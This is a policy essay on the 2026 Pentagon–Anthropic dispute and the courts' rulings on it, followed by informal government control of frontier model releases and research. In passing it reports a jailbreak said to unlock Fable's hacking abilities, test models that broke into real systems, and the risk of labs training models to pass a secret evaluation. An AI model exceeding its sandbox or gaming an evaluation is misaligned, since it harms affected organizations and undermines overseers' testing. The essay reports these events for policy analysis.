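In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This formal finding that a supplier endangers national security can bar it from government work, and Anthropic was the first American company to receive one. Biden's officials had relied on the labs' cooperation, and the dispute tested who decides how the armed forces use a private model when that cooperation fails.

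### What Anthropic's terms allowed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company one of its four large AI contracts.

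Anthropic had dropped many of its usual restrictions for the military, which could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans had always been in the terms, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably have heard about it from a contractor or a newspaper.

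Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can legally buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and a model could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. Better models would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen his objection to surveillance.

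### From the demand to the designation

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

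The distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

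Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Biden had used that law only to collect information from AI companies.

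Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this ban would have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power. His formal letters, which Anthropic received on 4 March, were narrower, covering Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's own purchasing.

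Agencies obeyed quickly. The NNSA, which had worked with Anthropic on nuclear testing, sent the company stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The war in Iran and the continued use of Claude

Hours after the announcements, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with help from Anthropic's tools, Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal also notes that Claude was supporting operations in Iran when Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk.

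The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended in early September, but on 25 September *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) described the removal as ongoing.

The government also kept talking to Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal finding, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

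Hegseth had claimed that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. The Pentagon's continued use of Anthropic's model makes that claim hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon's fears were false. Replacing a model in the middle of a war may be more dangerous than keeping one the department distrusts.

### What other labs agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth's post. It named mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions as prohibited uses. But OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes," and its ban on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

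Duffy points out that OpenAI's main way of enforcing these terms was to end the contract if the government broke them. Anthropic had also assumed it could end its contract.

Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard before the deadline, and Google reportedly agreed to similar wording in April. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them. The government could therefore have taken the milder step of buying from Anthropic's competitors on the terms it wanted, instead of blacklisting the company. A lab's limits on military use also do little to protect the public if a rival will sell without them.

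### Laws written for saboteurs

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defense procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written in | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
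| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that global manufacturing had exposed military computers to attack. In 2012 the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Duffy says both laws were responses to foreign threats, such as the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE and the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. The government had publicly used the 2018 law only once before, in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties, and only for intelligence agencies' contracts.

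Many lawyers therefore doubted that either law covered an American company that had openly refused a contract term. Anthropic had written its limits into the terms rather than hiding them, as a saboteur would hide changes to a product. The Pentagon also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, though it could have ended its contracts with Anthropic. Neither law let Hegseth forbid the military's suppliers from doing unrelated business with the company.

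The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. This unusually broad group did not persuade the appeals court.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. She wrote that the government's stated reasons looked "pretextual" and that its real motive seemed to be unlawful retaliation, Breaking Defense reported. She made the ruling final in August.

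Her main reason was freedom of speech. She found that Anthropic had taken part in a public debate, that the penalties would discourage others from doing so, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties without that motive.

Lin had plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." In the four-page memo giving the official reasons, Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without causing alarm.

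Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government offered no evidence that the company could do so and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, and that Hegseth should have given the company a hearing before imposing the penalties. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

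Lin said the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for criticizing it.

### The ruling in Washington

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. In September they upheld the designation.

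Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of the 2018 law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," Katsas wrote.

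Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version and could build its own limits into the next one, so Katsas did not need to find a hidden off switch. The Pentagon could avoid new limits by keeping an old version, but Katsas said the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber."

He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. He also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic had later put its case to the Pentagon and lost.

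Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage," and should cover only deceptive and subversive acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

Henderson's reading is more convincing. Every lab shapes its next model through training, so the majority's description of the danger fits OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal set it apart, and Henderson warned that the company that replaced it would face the same choice between obeying and being labeled a threat. The majority's definitions could cover a company that licenses a program for 500 computers and blocks it on the 501st, though the Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security.

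The two courts disagreed less about the laws than their outcomes suggest. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. They disagreed mainly about the government's motive, which is hard to settle because Anthropic was refusing the contract and criticizing the policy at the same time. The government could point out that Amodei had talked about AI safety for years without being punished. But it had also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model even after accepting the Pentagon's terms, which makes it harder to believe that the refusal alone created the risk.

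On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the judges would probably agree, since the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

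The government's appeal of Lin's March order was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could therefore use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the wider bans.

### The case for the government

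Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but the public cannot vote out a lab's chief executive. If every supplier added its own rules, private companies would gradually gain a say in military policy without answering to the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

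The bans also pose a practical problem, because people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" or a weapon becomes autonomous, and a commander may not have time to ask how Anthropic interprets the terms. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing an attack would reasonably see it as a reason to use another model. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

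Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on. His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its terms before it depends on a model, but a weaker reason to blacklist a company that has offered to leave.

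### The case for the company

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but claimed the right to decide what it would sell. The Navy had faced a similar choice with Marconi. It refused Marconi's royalty demands and bought German radios instead, without having to call Marconi a saboteur.

The company's objection to autonomous weapons also resembles an ordinary product warning. An aircraft maker can tell the Air Force that a plane is unsafe above a certain speed without claiming to command the Air Force. Officials often depend on the labs for such warnings, and will probably hear fewer of them if the government punishes labs for giving them.

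The ban on surveillance is harder to defend in this way, because Anthropic was making a moral judgment about what the government should do as well as a technical one about Claude. Anthropic's best answer is that limiting the government to "lawful" uses can offer little protection when the law is out of date and the government's own lawyers interpret it, sometimes in secret. A citizen who distrusts the government's interpretation may be glad that a supplier can refuse, but has no control over the supplier either.

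Anthropic's supporters also warned that punishing the company would deter others from working with the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses of AI. Duffy adds that the government had not designated any Chinese AI company a supply-chain risk, so American contractors might now see more regulatory risk in American models than in Chinese ones.

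The agreements with eight companies in May suggest that the threat did not deter the largest firms from selling to the Pentagon. It may have had more effect on which terms they would refuse, but that is harder to observe because companies negotiate in private.

### Whether powerful AI could stay under private terms

In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in March 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson noted that Amodei had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, Thompson argued, no government would let a private company build such a technology and also dictate how the military could use it. He argued that a company that tried should expect the government to either force it to submit or destroy it.

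Anthropic cannot easily tell officials that its product may decide the balance of power between nations and also expect them to treat the company like an ordinary software supplier. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI labs would end up in a government project for much the same reason.

But Thompson's argument is about how governments use power, and it doesn't settle whether this government used its power legally. Congress gave the state control of nuclear technology by passing the Atomic Energy Act, whereas Hegseth used purchasing laws meant for saboteurs. Anthropic also had no monopoly in February 2026, since OpenAI had a replacement contract almost at once. The government therefore had less reason to fear Anthropic's terms than if no other lab could have supplied a comparable model.

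Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so opposition to the designation extended beyond Trump's opponents. Duffy argues that Congress, rather than a company's terms of service, should set the legal limits of AI in war or surveillance. Four senior senators from both parties had asked the two sides to keep negotiating, but their letter arrived just before the talks ended.

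### Biden's officials and their rules

Several people from the Biden administration had ties to Anthropic's side of the dispute. Chhabra and Buchanan had worked for the company. Joshua Geltzer, who had been the National Security Council's legal adviser under Biden, joined Anthropic's legal team. Saif Khan, who had defended Biden's reporting rules as information gathering, signed the same brief as Ball.

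Sullivan had told The Verge in January that it was dangerous for an industry to "wear the jersey" of one party. He was not talking about this dispute, but his warning applies to it. A month later Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and a company that fears political punishment has a reason to show loyalty when it should be giving officials honest advice.

Biden had relied on voluntary cooperation in NSM-25. His White House had also published its limits on agencies' use of AI, so a supplier could read them before deciding whether to add its own. Those limits were still formally in force in February 2026, but they would not have resolved the dispute. They included no general ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and the separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban the weapons outright.

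Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than Biden's rules, and a Democratic defense secretary might also have objected to them. The memorandum gave no procedure for dealing with such a disagreement, beyond advice to have more than one supplier.

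## Government limits on model releases and research in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the armed forces could use Claude. In the same year, other parts of the Trump administration began to influence who else could use the newest models, and when. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, and OpenAI limited the launch of its own new model at the government's request. In December, news outlets reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause some of their research. The labs were still private companies, and Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models.

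### Mythos and its first users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. The announcement alarmed people across Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

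Anthropic had restricted the model without a government order. It had judged the model dangerous and was choosing who would get a head start on hackers. A less cautious company could have sold the same model to anyone who paid. Sullivan had worried about this kind of private power as he left office.

On 4 May, writers who had guided AI policy under presidents of different parties published a joint appeal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026). They warned that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" and that its development could overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government. They thought both parties could agree on clear steps but saw little urgency in Washington.

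CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic now needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that OpenAI needed the same approval for Daybreak, a similar program. The government handled these approvals through a program called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

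### The executive order of 2 June

That spring Kevin Hassett, who ran the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug," according to the legal and policy publication Just Security. The Food and Drug Administration can stop a company from selling a medicine, so Hassett was describing a licensing system.

President Trump was due to sign an order on model reviews on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House then scaled the order back, reportedly cutting the review period from 90 days to 30, and Trump signed it in private on 2 June.

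Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), outlines a review in four steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
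3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The government might see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do, because the 30 days come before the partners get it and the partners get it before the public. Biden's 2024 memorandum set no such period. Biden had made the Commerce Department's testing office the labs' main contact, while Trump gave the central decision to an intelligence agency.

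Trump also said he did not intend to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In another Just Security article, J. Benton Heath argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The first Just Security article praised the government's hacking test as a good foundation for reviewing models, but called it unfortunate that the test was voluntary.

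The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new funding and left "covered frontier model" undefined until officials completed work due on 1 August. A model would qualify based only on its hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not make it qualify. Biden's reporting rules had also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right." But his company wanted the Commerce Department's civilian testers, not the NSA, to judge models. Those testers' own independence came into doubt that autumn. As Farrell (2026) reports in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane also asked, "when do you hit the capability threshold?" Because the test is classified, a lab planning a launch may not know how close its model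 is to the threshold.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was about as capable as Mythos Preview but had safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. A few trusted organizations could use Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

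At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

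In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Commerce had not explained its concern in writing. The company understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that American and British government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, and that no tester had found a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities.

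*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and a conflicting one from Sacks. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

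Outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable alone did little for security. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Sacks's account contains a different explanation. If he was right, Anthropic lost its two best models after turning down a private request, and other labs would have to consider that when they received such a request.

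The government lifted the ban on 1 July, after 19 days. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, thought the ban had hurt people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. The policy newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the ban "the worst version" of licensing because it came after the model's release and followed no agreed test. Another critic complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration had bypassed its own ten-day-old order and used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had."

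Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Amodei had made the same argument in an essay that month, before the letter arrived.

### How export law reaches a model offered at home

Export controls normally stop goods from leaving the country, but most of Fable's users received only answers on a screen, and many were in the United States. The Commerce Department relied on three features of the Export Administration Regulations, the main rules on what companies may send abroad.

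The export rules cover technical information as well as goods. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

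The weak point is whether someone who uses a chatbot receives any controlled technology. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| Target | Who would lose access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who get past the safeguards | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
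| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Doubtfully, because the rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

After Bloomberg published the letter, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its legal basis. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but had applied it to all foreigners. It had not explained what those intelligence users might do with Fable. It had also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security.

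Commerce could argue that using a model amounts to receiving it, since a customer who asks enough questions can distill a copy. The worry is reasonable, but in a similar case the rules let a company in the United States give a foreigner a finished program without making a deemed export, even though an expert might laboriously work out the source code from it. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

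Under Biden, the Commerce Department briefly put some model weights on its list of controlled items. Trump's Commerce Department dropped that rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. The rule could have given the department its clearest legal basis for the Fable order a year later. A legal technology company challenged that order in court on 23 June. The ban ended eight days later, so the courts may never rule on whether a conversation with a model is an export.

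### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. The company had already shown the government its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it first released a preview to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had intended to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events.

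OpenAI broke no promise and lost only twelve days. It may also have benefited, since a company that lets officials look at a model first is less likely to take all the blame if the model causes harm. But OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models exactly two weeks earlier, and the government influenced both companies' releases before officials had designed the voluntary review that Trump had ordered.

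By the end of June, some people in the industry longed for a return to Biden's style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Many of them had backed Trump to escape it. Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required some paperwork but given officials no power to stop a release.

### The confidential framework

In early August the Office of the National Cyber Director invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies to review a draft of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the models to the internet.

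The administration reportedly finalized the framework within days and declined to publish it. Lawmakers were already criticizing an "ad-hoc" strategy, as Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Several senators wrote to ask for details. The legal advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under public records law and sued when that failed, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

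In October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed some of what the public did not know: which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether a participating lab could still share a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) had tested models with its American counterpart since 2024.

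Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He wrote for the center about the government's limits on AI models: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." Officials set the standard, approved the first users and decided when the public could use a model, and they had shown what might happen to a company that refused.

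No rule obliged OpenAI to wait, but the government does not need a written rule if a company expects to suffer for saying no. Conner's description therefore fits the summer of 2026 quite well. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thought the Fable ban might be a preview of how the June order would work. The arrangement is worse for companies than ordinary licensing, because someone refused a license can usually read the standard, ask for reasons and appeal.

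In December, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them down (VandeHei, 2026). He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models," but did not name them. If he is right, the government limited other models besides Fable and GPT-5.6, the two publicly known cases.

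### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

The government's influence extended furthest in cryptography, a field the NSA had nearly to itself until university researchers entered it in the 1970s. Here officials were concerned with the labs' discoveries, before any product was being considered.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist attack by future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

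The labs had promptly notified the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when." They withheld their methods and did not name any algorithm. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They did not announce a pause or mention any request for one.

Three days earlier, the NSA and two other federal bodies had said publicly that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat." The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. By then, agencies and large technology companies were urging everyone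 to switch to the new standards faster, according to Chow's *What to Know About the Growing AI Encryption Threat* (2026).

Only press reports describe the alleged request to pause. On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

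VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but attributed it to the Trump administration and did not know whether every lab had complied. He said Google had also reported progress, though less. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI. It is therefore well established that the labs told the government first and let it advise them on disclosure, while the request to pause is plausible but disputed.

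Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objected to slowing such research. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that cryptography grows stronger when people try to break it. She wanted careful disclosure, but thought nobody could assume that discoveries would stay in one country or a few labs. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the findings showed that today's encryption was failing, but she urged organizations to prepare faster. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in continuing their work, cited her in their statement.

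VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' results. That is a serious argument for keeping the research small, because it is hard for a lab to keep out a determined intelligence service, and a method that nobody has worked out cannot be stolen.

How much a pause could achieve depends on how far behind other countries are. At a Harvard forum on 5 October, Sullivan put the American lead over China in frontier AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). VandeHei dates the labs' private talks with the government to the summer. If Chinese models are six months behind, they might be able to find the same weaknesses in early 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their own encryption. This estimate is rough, since a lead in general ability may not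 carry over to one branch of mathematics. But it supports Goldwasser's main point that replacing the old encryption matters more than a pause, which might delay a theft but would not keep the weaknesses secret for long.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a flaw that endangers American communications may also help it break foreign ones. Nobody outside the government knows whether the agency had already found these flaws. It had good public reasons to want the research confined to a team it worked with, but it would have wanted the same thing if it had been using the flaws itself.

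### Three bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would replace these informal arrangements with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how closely the government could look inside a lab and how early it could step in:

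| Proposal | Access for the government | Power over the labs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations of models | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Evaluations of models | Must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Can block a model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

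The MONITOR Act would have made government approval of GPT-5.6 a legal requirement instead of a favor. The FRONTIER Act would interfere less with ordinary launches, but without binding standards, a company might still not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering the Biden officials' complaint that the state lacked inside knowledge. In the cryptography case, the government learned what the labs had found because the labs chose to report it. An evaluator working inside a lab might have known sooner, and would have been more likely to notice a discovery that the lab preferred to keep to itself. The proposal would also make developers liable for harm their models cause to outsiders without being instructed to, which could cover break-ins like those Anthropic disclosed in July. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage,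 so they would not have applied until the middle of 2028 even if Congress had passed the bill in December 2026.

None of the three had become law, and none would override stricter state laws.

### Influence without accountability

Informal pressure gave the government much of what Biden's officials had wanted. By the end of 2026 the NSA was examining models before release, officials had a say in who used them first, and the labs consulted the government before announcing a sensitive discovery. The government did not have to buy a lab or pay for its research. VandeHei called the NSA's role a kind of "secret regulatory regime" but praised the handling of the encryption findings as "smart, proactive thinking."

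There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. If the NSA published its hacking test, labs could train their models to pass it, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it. Courts generally expect such protections when the government requires permission to publish, though they have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech.

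Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell a security decision from a political one. Conner imagines a president approving one company's model while holding back a rival's, perhaps because the president's family has invested in the first company. He also imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that either has happened. In the Fable case, however, the government restricted a company that the Pentagon was already fighting in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. Even if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, many people had reason to doubt the government's motive.

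The companies are poorly placed to complain because they need the same officials' goodwill for their next launch. Anthropic protested openly in June but complied the same evening. A lab with fewer lawyers might drop a model without protest after a phone call that never becomes public.

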